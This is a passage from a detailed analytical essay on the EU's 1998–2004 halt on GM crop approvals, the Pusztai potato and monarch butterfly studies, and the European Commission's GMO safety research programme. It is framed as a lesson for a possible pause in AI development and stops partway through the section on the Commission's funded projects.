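# Biosafety research during the EU halt on GM crop approvals, and what it implies for an AI pause

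## How the EU stopped approving GM crops, 1998–2004

Between late 1998 and May 2004 the European Union (EU) authorised no new genetically modified (GM) crops. No law required the halt. Companies kept applying for approval under legislation that remained in force, and scientific committees kept assessing the applications, but national governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive, did not make the final decisions. Diplomats and campaigners called this a de facto moratorium. During the same years the EU and several governments funded a lot of research on the safety of GM crops. The episode is therefore relevant to whether safety research done during a pause in artificial intelligence (AI) development can help decide how the pause ends.

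### GM crops, risk assessment and precaution

A GM crop is a crop whose genetic material scientists have changed by inserting DNA in the laboratory. EU law uses the wider term genetically modified organism (GMO), which also covers bacteria, live vaccines and cut flowers. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990), which governed approvals until October 2002, defined a GMO as an organism whose genes people have changed in a way that neither mating nor natural recombination would produce. It did not cover plants that breeders had altered by mutagenesis, the use of radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations.

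Most of the disputed crops were Bt crops, herbicide-tolerant crops, or both. A Bt crop makes an insect-killing protein found in the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. A herbicide-tolerant crop survives a broad-spectrum weedkiller such as glyphosate or glufosinate, so a farmer can spray the whole field while the crop is growing. Bt11, the maize whose approval ended the halt, has both traits. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 May 2004* (2004), it contains a synthetic version of the Bt gene and a second bacterial gene, *pat*, which protects the plant from glufosinate. A stretch of DNA from a cauliflower virus switches on each gene.

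Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of how likely and how serious harm to health or the environment would be if a particular GMO left the laboratory. Assessors work case by case, so approving one GM maize does not determine whether the next will be approved. Developers must work step by step, moving from the greenhouse to small trials and then to larger ones only if the results of each stage support the next. Deciding how to respond to an estimated risk is political, and in the EU the member states' governments share in that decision.

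The precautionary principle, which concerns that political decision, permits protective measures before science has established a suspected harm. Directive 90/220 rested on the older idea of prevention and does not name the precautionary principle, although the EU treaty did by the late 1990s. The fullest wording from the period is in the Biosafety Protocol, a United Nations treaty on trade in living GMOs. As the European Communities (2004), the EU's legal name in trade disputes, summarised it, a country may restrict an import even when the extent of a possible harm is scientifically uncertain. The protocol gives countries this right but does not oblige them to use it. One of its annexes adds that missing knowledge does not necessarily indicate either risk or safety.

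### The authorisation procedure

Directive 90/220 had separate rules for field experiments and sales. A scientist or company that wanted to plant a GM crop for research needed the consent of one national authority, which had 90 days to answer. Other member states could comment but not vote.

Consent to sell a product was valid in the whole EU, and all member states therefore took part in the decision:

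1. The company submitted a dossier, including its own risk assessment, to the authority of the country where it first wanted to sell the product. That authority had 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for further data, either to reject the application or to send it to the Commission with a favourable opinion.
2. The Commission passed the dossier to the other member states, which had 60 days to raise objections and give reasons. If nobody objected, the first authority gave its consent and the product could go on sale.
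3. If an objection stood, the Commission in practice asked one of its scientific committees for an opinion. Directive 90/220 contains no such step. From 2003 the new European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) took over this work.
4. The Commission put a draft decision to a regulatory committee of officials from the member states. They voted by qualified majority, a weighted count in which, as the trade news service BioWorld reported, approval needed 62 of 87 votes. With that majority the Commission adopted the decision.
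5. Without it, the Commission had to send the proposal to the Council, where the member states' ministers meet. The ministers could adopt or reject it, in each case only by qualified majority. If they had done neither after three months, the directive obliged the Commission to adopt its own proposal.

A group of states with 26 votes could thus prevent an approval in the committee and again in the Council. Under the treaty, France and Italy had ten votes each, Greece five, Denmark three and Luxembourg two, for a total of thirty. But rejection also took 62 votes, so such a group could not reject a crop on its own. If the Council failed to decide within three months, the Commission had to approve the crop, which meant that under the rules a blocking minority could only delay approval.

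In practice, applications stalled before the final step. BioWorld reported that some months after the ministers' meeting of June 1999, the regulatory committee declined for the second time to vote on two herbicide-tolerant oilseed rapes and a fodder beet, on the grounds that the applicants had supplied too little information. The halt also depended on the Commission, which did not push applications to the stage where it would have had to approve crops against the declared wishes of a large group of governments. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later ruled on a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina. According to the summary on the legal database InforMEA, the panel found that acts or omissions by five member states "and/or" the Commission had prevented approvals, which left open who was responsible.

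### The last approvals and the declarations of June 1999

Companies obtained 18 consents under Directive 90/220 between 1992 and 1998. The trade news site SeedQuest published the Commission's list of them, with dates, in *European Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn* (2004). Eleven were for crops (four for oilseed rape, four for maize, and one each for soybean, chicory and tobacco). The other seven were for vaccines (three), carnations (three) and a kit that detects antibiotic residues in milk. The last crop approvals came on 22 April 1998, for an oilseed rape, the herbicide-tolerant maize T25, the Bt maize MON 810, and Bt11 maize for import and processing. On 20 October 1998 the Netherlands gave consent for two more carnations, one with a longer vase life and one with a changed colour. No other state objected, so the flowers needed no vote. Some accounts therefore date the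 start of the halt to spring 1998, when the last crops were approved, and others to the autumn, when the carnations were.

Some governments were already resisting by then. Austria and Luxembourg had banned a Bt maize in February 1997, soon after its approval. France had sponsored two oilseed rapes through the EU procedure, but after the Commission approved them in June 1997, France withheld the national consent that was supposed to follow. The Commission's list still recorded them as "not finally approved" in 2001. In May 1998 the Commission published a proposal for a stricter directive. According to the EU's research news service CORDIS, the chairman of a meeting held under the Austrian presidency in the second half of that year called the existing situation "far from satisfactory", and several delegations reported on their national restrictions.

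The EU's environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24–25 June 1999, and France asked for a formal moratorium. Britain objected that one would be illegal, and the ministers rejected the request after a session of about 20 hours (Castle, *EU agrees on tougher GM food control*, 1999). Twelve of the 15 governments then stated their intentions in two declarations. The full text of both is on eu.dk, the Danish parliament's EU information site (*Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering*, 1999).

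Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg signed the stricter declaration. They asked the Commission for complete draft rules on labelling and traceability, the ability to follow a GM product through the supply chain. They said that until the EU adopted such rules, they would take steps to have "any new authorisations for growing and placing on the market suspended". Castle reported that the five would form a blocking minority if a company sought a licence in the meantime.

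Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden signed the other declaration. They promised "a thoroughly precautionary approach" and quick work on the revised directive, and they intended to apply its principles immediately as far as the law allowed. They also said they would not authorise any GMO without proof that it had "no adverse effect" on people's health or the environment. Contemporary reports, including edie's *EU*, left Spain off this list, but the declaration's text includes it. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither declaration.

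### The conditions for resuming

Three laws answered the ministers' demands:

- Directive 2001/18/EC, which replaced Directive 90/220 in October 2002, laid down common principles for risk assessment and made companies monitor their products after sale.
- Regulation 1829/2003 created a separate authorisation for GM food and feed and required a label on all food made from a GMO, including refined oils.
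- Regulation 1830/2003 obliged businesses to keep and pass on information about GM products at every stage of sale.

Both regulations applied in full from April 2004.

Neither declaration named an experiment or study as a condition for resuming approvals. The five governments asked only for legislation. The seven demanded proof of no adverse effect, which was closer to a scientific condition, but they did not specify which effects they meant, how large an effect would matter or who would judge the proof. Nobody could meet this demand if it were taken literally, because an experiment can show that an effect is probably smaller than some limit but cannot rule out every effect.

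If the seven meant the judgement of the EU's own scientific committees, several crops had already met the condition. A list carried by SeedQuest shows that the fodder beet on which the regulatory committee twice declined to vote had received a favourable opinion on 23 June 1998, a year before the declarations. Two GM cottons had received theirs on 14 July 1998, and the oilseed rape Ms8/Rf3 on 19 May 1998. All four crops were still waiting for approval in May 2004.

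The EU's lawyers later gave science a larger role in their account to the WTO panel. They argued that, from the mid-1990s, new scientific understanding had exposed gaps in Directive 90/220. National authorities disagreed about what a risk assessment should contain, and companies had no duty to monitor long-term effects. Several governments therefore made clear that they could not vote for individual products until the EU had addressed these problems. This is a defendant's account, and in the same submission the EU denied that any general suspension existed. Still, uncertainty about long-term effects plausibly influenced some governments. Even on this account, though, they were waiting for a duty to monitor, which a legislature can adopt without any new finding about the crops.

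### Attempts to restart

The Commission first tried to restart approvals in July 2000, with what it called an "interim approach". It would write the main requirements of the coming laws (labelling, traceability and monitoring) into each new authorisation, so that approvals could resume before the laws were ready. In January 2004 it reported that the approach had produced no authorisations, in a communication reprinted in *Commission Pushes for GMO Green Light* (Times Higher Education, 2004).

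A Canadian government *Chronology* that runs to March 2003 describes what happened in between. Canada was a party to the trade dispute and had an interest in making the EU look evasive, but the entries are specific. In July 2001 the Commission proposed the labelling and traceability rules and assured the United States that approvals would soon restart. In October 2001 the member states refused, and eight of them declared that the rules had to be in operation first. The Commission had expected the new directive to end the deadlock when it took effect in October 2002, but it did not. A Commission spokeswoman, Pia Ahrenkilde, said the moratorium had no legal basis and was "a political problem". David Byrne, the commissioner for health and consumer protection, said the labelling rules were a matter of consumer choice and had nothing to do with public health.

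Some member states added new conditions for ending the halt as the earlier ones were close to being met. When ministers agreed on the labelling and traceability rules in December 2002, Denmark asked for the halt to continue until the EU also had a law on liability for environmental damage. Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, predicted that some governments would "take every chance to move the goal posts". In January 2003 nine states demanded legislation on coexistence, the separation of GM from conventional and organic farming, before the EU approved any GM seed for planting. The Commission left coexistence to the member states and issued only a recommendation, in July 2003.

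By the end of 2003, the labelling and traceability regulations were law, and the WTO had set up its panel in August. The Commission linked the two in its communication of January 2004, arguing that the EU had to show its trading partners that its approval procedure worked. It said that if the Council failed to decide on the next product within three months, the Commission should approve it alone.

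That product was sweet corn from Bt11 maize, for people to eat fresh or canned. The Swiss company Novartis, whose successor in this business was Syngenta, had applied to the Dutch authorities in February 1999 under a separate regulation on novel foods, which had much the same sequence of committee, Council and Commission. The Dutch assessors concluded in May 2000 that the corn was as safe as conventional sweet corn. Other member states objected, but the EU's Scientific Committee on Food examined their objections and agreed with the Dutch in April 2002. The French food safety agency raised further concerns in November 2003, but the European Commission found nothing scientifically new in them. The table shows the two votes that followed, with weighted totals calculated from the treaty.

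| Vote on Bt11 sweet corn | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory committee, 8 December 2003 | Britain, Finland, Ireland, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden (33) | Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal (29) | Belgium, Germany, Italy (25) |
| Council, 26 April 2004 | Britain, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden (35) | Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal (29) | Belgium, Germany, Spain (23) |

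Neither vote came close to 62. The labelling and traceability rules had begun to apply eight days before the Council voted, and the five governments of 1999 had said their suspension would last until those rules were in place. Of the five, Italy voted in favour, but Denmark, France, Greece and Luxembourg still voted against. The Commission then used the power it had held throughout and authorised the corn for ten years, with the label "genetically modified sweet maize", on 19 May 2004, more than five years after the application.

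The decision was a small one, since Europeans had been eating oil, flour and syrup from Bt11 maize since 1998 and the new authorisation covered only sweet corn grown outside Europe. Johan Vanhemelrijck, who headed the industry association EuropaBio, told Scott in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that it was a step forward, "but not really a very big one". In June 2004 the regulatory committee again failed to reach a qualified majority, this time on importing a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape (Times Higher Education, *Decision on genetically modified oilseed rape to be referred to Council*, 2004). Approvals resumed because the Commission was now willing to act without a majority.

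### What stopped and what continued

The EU stopped granting new EU-wide consents to sell GMOs for planting, import or processing, and new food authorisations under the full procedure. According to a Commission overview in Times Higher Education (2004), 22 applications were pending under the new directive in January 2004. Eleven were for import and processing only, and the rest included cultivation.

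Crops approved before the halt remained legal. Farmers in Spain grew Bt maize throughout, and importers kept bringing in GM soybeans, which had been approved for import and processing in April 1996. However, a safeguard clause in Directive 90/220 let a member state provisionally ban an approved product if it had "justifiable reasons" to see a risk. Governments used the clause nine times: Austria three times, France twice, and Britain, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg once each. The Commission sent their evidence to its scientific committees, which in all nine cases found nothing new that would justify overturning the approval. The EU was supposed to settle each ban within three months, but the bans stayed in place for years because the Commission could not find a majority for lifting them either.

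Some new GM foods also reached the market. Under the novel foods regulation, a company needed only to notify the Commission if a food was "substantially equivalent" to a conventional one, typically a refined oil. Six products entered this way between November 1999 and December 2002: oils from three oilseed rapes and two cottons, and a vitamin made by a modified bacterium. All five plants were awaiting consent under Directive 90/220 or its successor at the time, so farmers could not grow them even though shops could sell their oil.

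Field experiments also remained legal, although some press chronologies wrongly report that the EU banned them. The declarations of June 1999 concerned authorisations for growing and selling GM products. Research plantings had a separate procedure, in which scientists applied to a single national authority and no blocking minority of member states could form. The number of field experiments still fell steeply during the halt, and in January 2004 the Commission complained of an "exodus of researchers".

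## Two alarming laboratory experiments: Pusztai's potatoes and the monarch butterfly

Two small laboratory experiments made headlines around the start of the halt, and campaigners against GM crops took up both. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a protein scientist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, announced on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. In May 1999 three researchers at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that pollen from Bt maize had killed caterpillars of the monarch butterfly. Scientists largely settled the butterfly question within two and a half years by measuring pollen in maize fields. The official response to the potato experiment was to review Pusztai's own data.

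### What the rats ate

The Scottish Office's agriculture department funded the potato research, which Pusztai coordinated. He later put the grant at £1.6 million, shared by the Rowett, Durham University and the Scottish Crop Research Institute. Scientists at Durham had given the potatoes a snowdrop gene for a lectin, *Galanthus nivalis* agglutinin (GNA). Lectins are proteins that bind to sugars on the surface of cells, and many are toxic. GNA poisons insects, but Pusztai had found it harmless to mammals in earlier experiments, according to the campaign site GMWatch. It therefore looked like a good candidate for protecting crops, though nobody had applied to sell these potatoes.

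The experiment that Pusztai eventually published lasted ten days. Groups of six rats ate ordinary potatoes, ordinary potatoes with GNA mixed in, or GM potatoes that produced GNA, and the potatoes were either raw or cooked. Stanley Ewen, a pathologist at Aberdeen University, then measured the thickness of the lining of the stomach and several parts of the gut.

The three diets were meant to separate two possible causes. If rats that ate potatoes with added GNA differed from rats that ate plain potatoes, the lectin was responsible. If rats that ate GM potatoes differed from rats that ate potatoes with added GNA, something else about the GM potatoes was responsible. Ewen and Pusztai reported both kinds of difference, which *Science, safety, and trust* summarises. The stomach lining was thicker in rats that had eaten GNA from either source. In the jejunum, the middle part of the small intestine,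 the lining had grown only in rats fed GM potatoes. Ewen and Pusztai suggested that the genetic modification itself might have caused this, either through other DNA inserted with the lectin gene or through where the new DNA had landed in the potato's genome.

This suggestion was alarming because it could apply to any GM crop. A toxic lectin is a problem for only one product, and *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* argues that standard tests on the purified protein would have stopped the potato long before it reached a shop. But those tests cannot detect harm caused by the process of inserting the gene.

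### From television to *The Lancet*

Pusztai went public in an interview more than a year before he published. He claimed that rats fed GM potatoes had stunted growth and defective immune systems. The Rowett suspended him. According to Farmers Weekly's *Review of work of GM scientist* (1999), the institute said that nothing supported these claims and that Pusztai was "muddled" about trials nobody had carried out. The Rowett later let his annual contract lapse. The Independent (1999) reported that when members of parliament asked him in March 1999 why he had compared the public to guinea pigs, he replied that there had been very little research proving GM food safe.

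Two expert bodies reviewed the work that spring. The Committee on Toxicity, which advises the government, concluded in its *Statement on studies of potatoes genetically modified to produce Galanthus nivalis lectin* that the studies could not, by themselves, define the effects of the potatoes on rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, sent the data to six anonymous reviewers. Its *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999) called the work "flawed in many aspects of design, execution and analysis" and advised against drawing any conclusions from it. Pusztai objected that his reports were internal documents and unsuitable for peer review. The Royal Society replied that they were already public, in the media and on the internet, and that he had mentioned further information but had not provided it.

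*The Lancet* published the gut measurements on 16 October 1999, with a critical commentary by three Dutch scientists. Richard Horton, the journal's editor, had consulted six referees. According to a press report reposted by the American policy group IATP, three recommended publication, a statistician pointed out flaws that the authors then corrected, and one objected outright. The sixth called the conclusion wild speculation but wanted the paper published, to avoid accusations of a conspiracy to suppress it. Horton said publication was "not a vindication of Pusztai's earlier claims".

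### The objections to the potato experiment

The GM potatoes differed from the ordinary ones in more than the inserted DNA. According to the Royal Society, they contained almost 20% less protein, and in a longer trial of 110 days Pusztai's group had to give the rats on GM potatoes extra protein to comply with rules against starving animals. That supplement may have been inadequate. GMWatch defends the design by pointing out that all the diets supplied the same energy and the same amount of protein, but the protein may have differed in quality, and potatoes also vary in other substances. The Parrott Lab, a plant-breeding group at the University of Georgia, pointed out that these include glycoalkaloids, natural compounds that irritate the gut even at low doses.

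Better controls could have dealt with this. Aaron Klug, the Royal Society's president, complained that no group of rats had eaten ordinary potatoes on a reduced-protein diet, according to edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*. The Royal Society's reviewers also wanted trials with several distinct strains of GM potato. If rats reacted in the same way to every strain, the inserted DNA would be the most likely cause, whereas a reaction to only one could be due to some peculiarity of that strain.

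Six rats per group is also very few. Small groups usually hide real effects, so a difference big enough to show up in six rats could deserve attention if it came from a single comparison planned in advance. But Ewen and Pusztai examined five parts of the digestive tract, in rats on raw and cooked potatoes, with three pairs of diets to compare, which makes 30 possible comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two "significant" differences on average. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Measurements from the same rat are related, so the true figure differs, but one striking result in the jejunum is still weak evidence. *Rats fed bad diets have lots of changes in their gut* (GMO Pundit, 2005) reproduced the table from *The Lancet* and noted that the differences were scattered across all the diets, including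 those without GM potatoes. The Parrott Lab claims that the harmful effects disappear after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

Some objections matter less. The Committee on Toxicity observed that raw potato starch is bad for rats, but every group that ate raw potatoes was exposed to it, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between those groups. The Royal Society believed that the people taking the measurements knew which rats had eaten what, which can cause unconscious bias. The Committee on Toxicity also asked whether the gut lining had thickened because it had more cells or larger ones, and Ewen had not yet checked.

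The experiment could not show that genetic modification caused the damage, because the potatoes it compared differed in too many other ways. Even 60 rats per group, blind measurement and flawless statistics would not have fixed that. The small groups and many comparisons raise a more basic doubt about whether there was any effect to explain, which a larger trial could have resolved. Pusztai's television claim about immunity had even weaker support. The Royal Society's reviewers found that his group had applied the wrong statistical tests, and that the appropriate comparisons left no interpretable differences. The reviewers did not conclude that the potatoes were safe, and they called for new studies with clear hypotheses and enough animals. Some later European feeding trials did use better-matched diets.

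### Pollen on milkweed

Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, which often grows in and around American maize fields. The Bt protein in most GM maize kills caterpillars of the European corn borer, a moth, and maize pollen blows onto nearby plants. John Losey, Linda Rayor and Maureen Carter therefore asked what happens when a monarch caterpillar eats Bt pollen along with its milkweed.

They misted milkweed leaves with water and used a spatula to tap Bt pollen onto some and ordinary maize pollen onto others, leaving a third group without pollen. Each treatment had five leaves, with five three-day-old caterpillars on each leaf. After four days, 14 of the 25 caterpillars on leaves with Bt pollen (56%) were alive, and all the others had survived. The survivors on Bt pollen weighed 0.16 grams on average, compared with 0.38 grams for caterpillars on leaves without pollen. Pollen itself caused part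 of that gap, because caterpillars also ate less on leaves with ordinary pollen.

The biggest weakness was that nobody counted the pollen grains in the dose. The researchers matched the amount by eye to what they saw on leaves from maize fields. The ordinary pollen also came from an unrelated maize variety, so the comparison had some of the same problem as Pusztai's. That problem mattered less here because biologists already knew that this Bt protein kills caterpillars.

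The pollen came from Bt11 maize, according to *A mathematical model of exposure of non-target Lepidoptera to Bt-maize pollen*, but later measurements found hardly any toxin in Bt11 pollen, which made the result puzzling. A likely explanation is that the caterpillars ate something besides pollen. The Parrott Lab's *GMO corn kills monarch butterflies* attributes the result to crushed anthers, the parts of the flower that hold the pollen, that got into the sample during collection. Toxicity tests published in 2001 also suggested that contaminants from processing could reduce survival and produce spurious results.

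Unlike Pusztai, Losey published his results before they received publicity. Prospect's *The butterfly flap* recounts that *Science* rejected the report and that *Nature* sent it to two reviewers, who urged publication. Losey cautioned that the laboratory result alone could not establish a risk in the field, although the paper also referred to "potentially profound implications" for monarch conservation. The Independent presented the study to British readers as the strongest evidence yet that GM crops posed a significant risk to wildlife.

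### Risk as toxicity times exposure

Twenty-nine scientists in the United States and Canada studied the question in 1999 and 2000, and six papers appeared together in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in October 2001. The scientists used the standard approach for pesticides, in which risk depends on toxicity (how much pollen it takes to harm a caterpillar) and exposure (how much pollen caterpillars actually encounter). Losey's team had shown toxicity at an unknown dose and had not measured exposure.

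The results of the toxicity tests differed greatly between maize lines. According to *Butterflies and Bt corn*, the US Department of Agriculture's account of the research, pollen from the three most common lines, including Bt11 and MON 810, had no significant effect on caterpillars below about 1,000 grains per square centimetre of leaf. Pollen from an older line, Bt176, affected them at 10 grains.

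To measure exposure, the researchers counted pollen on milkweed leaves across the American maize belt. The table shows their averages divided by the toxicity figures. A result above 1 means the average leaf carried enough pollen to cause the effect. For Bt176, the table also shows the ratio to the lethal dose, the amount that kills half the caterpillars, which two experiments had put at 161 and 389 grains. Wolt, Peterson and colleagues (2003) calculated this ratio the same way in *A Screening Level Approach for Nontarget Insect Risk Assessment*.

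| Where the milkweed grew | Average pollen (grains/cm²) | Bt11 and MON 810: ratio to 1,000 grains | Bt176: ratio to 10 grains | Bt176: ratio to the lethal dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the field | 170.6 | 0.17 | 17 | 0.44–1.06 |
| Field edge | 63.1 | 0.06 | 6.3 | 0.16–0.39 |
| 1 metre away | 35.4 | 0.04 | 3.5 | 0.09–0.22 |
| 2 metres away | 14.2 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.04–0.09 |
| 4–5 metres away | 8.1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.02–0.05 |

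The average milkweed leaf in a field of Bt176 therefore carried roughly a lethal dose for young caterpillars, while one in a field of Bt11 carried about a sixth of the amount needed for any visible harm. The doses differed because Bt176 pollen contains much more toxin. Wolt and colleagues give 1.14 to 2.35 micrograms per gram as typical for Bt176, and less than 0.09 for Bt11 and MON 810. The developers of Bt176 had attached the Bt gene to a genetic switch that is active in pollen, whereas the viral switch in Bt11 works poorly there.

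A monarch caterpillar is at risk only if it lives in or near a maize field, is small while the maize is shedding pollen, is near Bt maize, and eats a leaf with enough pollen on it. The published numbers give a rough upper limit on how much of the population meets all four conditions. Suppose that every monarch in Minnesota and Wisconsin grew up inside a maize field. About 40% of the small caterpillars there overlapped with pollen shed, and Bt maize made up 19% of the maize area, so 7.6% would have met Bt pollen. Only 5% of leaf samples had more than 600 grains per square centimetre, which is still short of the 1,000 needed for harm, so fewer than 0.4% of the caterpillars would have met even that much Bt pollen. In Iowa, where the overlap was only 15%, the result is below 0.15%.

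In their formal assessment, *Impact of Bt corn pollen on monarch butterfly populations* (2001), Sears, Hellmich and colleagues concluded that current commercial varieties had a "negligible" effect. That conclusion depended on which varieties farmers were growing. Most leaves inside a field of Bt176 would exceed 10 grains, so if all the Bt maize had been Bt176, nearly all of the 7.6% could have been harmed. But Bt176 never covered more than 2% of the maize area, and its seller did not seek to renew its registration in 2001. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the first Bt maize in 1995 without testing it on monarchs, reasoning that few butterflies would be exposed. That proved roughly correct, but harm also stayed low because farmers had mostly bought other lines.

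Losey's team was also right that monarchs are vulnerable to the toxin. Wolt and colleagues, two of whom worked for the maize developer Dow AgroSciences, checked whether a rough estimate from older literature would have given the same answer as the fieldwork. They estimated monarchs' sensitivity from data on pest species, but monarchs turned out to be nine times as sensitive as estimated, and more sensitive than any other moth or butterfly tested until then. They also overestimated the pollen at the field edge 33-fold. The two errors partly cancelled out, and the estimate still correctly identified the field and its immediate edge as the area of concern.

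### How firm was the "negligible" verdict?

Not everyone accepted the conclusion at once. Jesse and Obrycki (2000), in *Field deposition of Bt transgenic corn pollen*, had found that caterpillars died on leaves naturally dusted with Bt maize pollen in the field, and they expected the highest losses inside maize fields or within three metres of them. In September 2001, Reuters reported in *Scientists fear new threat to butterflies from Bt corn* that four scientists had urged the EPA to renew Bt maize for only one year and to investigate a new possible risk to monarchs.

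The toxicity tests left a gap in the evidence because they had exposed caterpillars for at most five days. Five later experiments kept caterpillars on naturally dusted leaves throughout pollen shed, at pollen densities typical of the inside of a field, and about 24% fewer reached adulthood. This weakens the argument that ordinary field doses are harmless, but the other factors still apply. Combining the 24% with the same pessimistic figures for Minnesota and Wisconsin gives a loss of about 1.8% of caterpillars, and about 0.7% for Iowa. Those losses are small, though several times the first estimate, and they would grow with the area of Bt maize.

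In Europe, where the butterflies and plants are different, EFSA still advises a 20-metre gap between MON 810 and protected habitats with susceptible species. The risk is largely hypothetical, according to EFSA's *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post-market environmental monitoring report*, because nobody has yet identified a species sensitive enough to be in danger.

### Why one question got an answer

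The monarch researchers began fieldwork in the summer of 1999 and presented their first results in Chicago that November, only six months after the *Nature* paper. One of them, Mark Sears, had already found that 90% of pollen grains landed within five yards of the field, according to a report reposted by IATP. In December the EPA sent companies questions to answer before it decided whether to renew the registrations for Bt maize. It extended them on 16 October 2001, a week after the PNAS papers appeared in print.

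Money does not explain the difference. The USDA's research service and an industry association together provided just over $200,000 for the monarch studies, a fraction of the potato project's grant, and Environment Canada funded similar work in Ontario. Industry funding could have damaged the results' credibility, but the committee that chose the projects included a Monsanto employee and a member of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of GM crops. The teams agreed on common methods, so they could pool their data.

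The narrowness of the monarch question helped more. Everyone knew which toxin, insect and plant to study, and what measurement would count as reassuring. Pusztai's suggestion that genetic modification itself might be harmful had no such limits. The Royal Society's reviewers thought that clarifying it would take a large number of extremely complex tests on many strains of potato, for a product that nobody intended to sell.

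The monarch researchers also worked in countries that had not halted the crop. Bt maize covered about a quarter of the maize area in the American Midwest, so they could measure how farmers grew it and where the pollen went. They took some 5,000 measurements of pollen on milkweed leaves. Scientists can measure toxicity in a laboratory, and they can estimate some of the exposure from ordinary maize, whose pollen travels in the same way. But the share of fields planted with each line depends on what farmers buy. The drawback of this approach was that butterflies remained exposed during the research, and the harm could have been considerable if Bt176 had been the market leader.

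### The link to the politics of 1999

Neither scare can have started the EU's halt, because the last crop approvals came in April 1998, four months before Pusztai's interview. Austria and Luxembourg had banned a Bt maize more than a year before that.

It is harder to say whether the scares prolonged the halt. The USDA made the most direct claim, writing that the European Commission reacted to the monarch paper by freezing the approval process for Bt maize. Even if it did, the process had already gone 13 months without approving a crop. The environment ministers met in Luxembourg five weeks after the *Nature* paper, so the paper could plausibly have influenced their mood. But the five governments that went furthest asked for labelling and traceability, and neither measure would have protected caterpillars.

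The evidence for a political effect is better in Britain. Times Higher Education wrote in October 1999 that news of Pusztai's research had "sparked a national crisis" over GM food. In March 1999 the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, ordered a review of how the government handled public concern about subjects such as genetic engineering. GMWatch quotes government minutes from February 1999 in which officials worried that asking for evidence of long-term effects would "look like we are not sure about their safety". Yet the British government, the one most exposed to the Pusztai affair, was among the least willing to stop approvals. It opposed a formal moratorium in June 1999 and signed neither declaration.

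## What the European Commission paid for, 1985–2010

The potato and monarch studies cost little compared with the European Commission's own research on GMO safety. The Commission began funding such work in 1982, and by 2010 it put the total at more than €300 million. It published reviews of the results in 2001 and 2010. Supporters of GM crops often cite the 2010 review, usually for a single sentence about risk, but that sentence is weaker evidence than the size of the programme suggests.

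### The two reviews

Charles Kessler and Ioannis Economidis edited the first review, *EC-sponsored Research on Safety of Genetically Modified Organisms*. It covered 81 projects from 1985 to 2000, involving over 400 research teams and about €70 million of Commission money, according to CORDIS's *Commission presents GMO research projects*. Besides crops, the projects dealt with GM fish, vaccines, biological pest control and microbes that clean up polluted soil. Philippe Busquin, the research commissioner, wrote in the review's introduction that its main purpose was to show how the Commission had tackled a lack of knowledge.

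It did not move the governments that were blocking approvals. CORDIS reported its publication alongside their refusal in October 2001 to lift the halt.

The second review, the European Commission's *A decade of EU-funded GMO research* (2010), covers 50 projects, more than 400 research groups and about €200 million in grants. The average grant had grown from under €0.9 million to about €4 million. Some newer projects were very large. SIGMEA, which studied how farmers could grow GM and conventional crops side by side, had 42 partners besides its coordinator.

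The grants in the two reviews add up to about €270 million, so the figure of €300 million must include some spending that neither review covers. Each review counts more than 400 groups, but the 2010 review gives a combined total of only "more than 500". If all three counts are close to the actual numbers, about 300 groups took part in both periods.

### "Not per se more risky"

In a three-page introduction, Economidis, Danuta Cichocka and Jens Högel wrote that the main conclusion from more than 130 projects was that GMOs "are not per se more risky than e.g. conventional plant breeding technologies". This much-quoted conclusion draws on 81 projects from the first review and 50 from the second, including those on fish and vaccines.

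The three authors did not explain how they had reached this conclusion. They gave no rules for selecting or weighing results, and they did not combine measurements across projects. The rest of the book consists of essays by invited experts and summaries of individual projects, many of them written by the researchers in the first person. According to a legal notice, the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the Commission's. The sentence is therefore the judgement of three people who knew the programme well, one of whom had co-edited the first review.

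The general conclusion about risk was not based on a formal synthesis or anything similar. A formal synthesis would have started from a defined question, looked for every relevant study, including those the Commission had not funded, and, where possible, pooled the measurements in a meta-analysis. SIGMEA's researchers did something close to this for gene flow, the movement of inserted genes to other plants through pollen or seed. They collected more than 100 data sets from 22 partners, checked their quality and analysed them together. About two-thirds of the data concerned oilseed rape and its close relatives, and only a small part concerned ecological effects.

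The words "per se" also limit the conclusion to the claim that genetic modification does not by itself make a plant more dangerous. A particular GM crop could still be more dangerous, and the monarch research had already shown that one Bt maize could be far more toxic to caterpillars than another.

Most projects that looked for harm compared a GM plant with its closest unmodified relative, which shows what the new gene does in that plant. To compare genetic modification with conventional breeding, researchers would also need to know how often conventional breeding produces harmful varieties. The ECOGEN project partly addressed this by testing eight pairs of Bt and non-Bt maize. Its researchers found that soil life differed between maize varieties but could not link the differences to the Bt gene.

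In its press release, *Commission publishes compendium of results of EU-funded research on genetically modified crops*, the European Commission made a stronger claim, that the projects had found "no scientific evidence associating GMOs with higher risks" for the environment, food or animal feed. That is hard to reconcile with the book, in which SIGMEA's researchers reported that the herbicides used on herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape could deplete weeds and the insects that depend on them, reducing biodiversity within fields. They added that the choice of crop or sowing season made a bigger difference, and the harm came from the herbicide, not from the inserted gene. But a farmer who plants the crop will normally use the herbicide too. Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, by then the research commissioner, was more cautious in the same release and called for "strong safeguards".

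### What the 50 projects did

The European Commission divided the 50 projects by subject into four chapters: 21 on the environment, 10 on food safety, 9 on biomaterials and biofuels, and 10 on policy and communication. A project on the environment did not necessarily look for environmental harm. The table sorts the same projects by their main aim, as inferred from their titles and descriptions.

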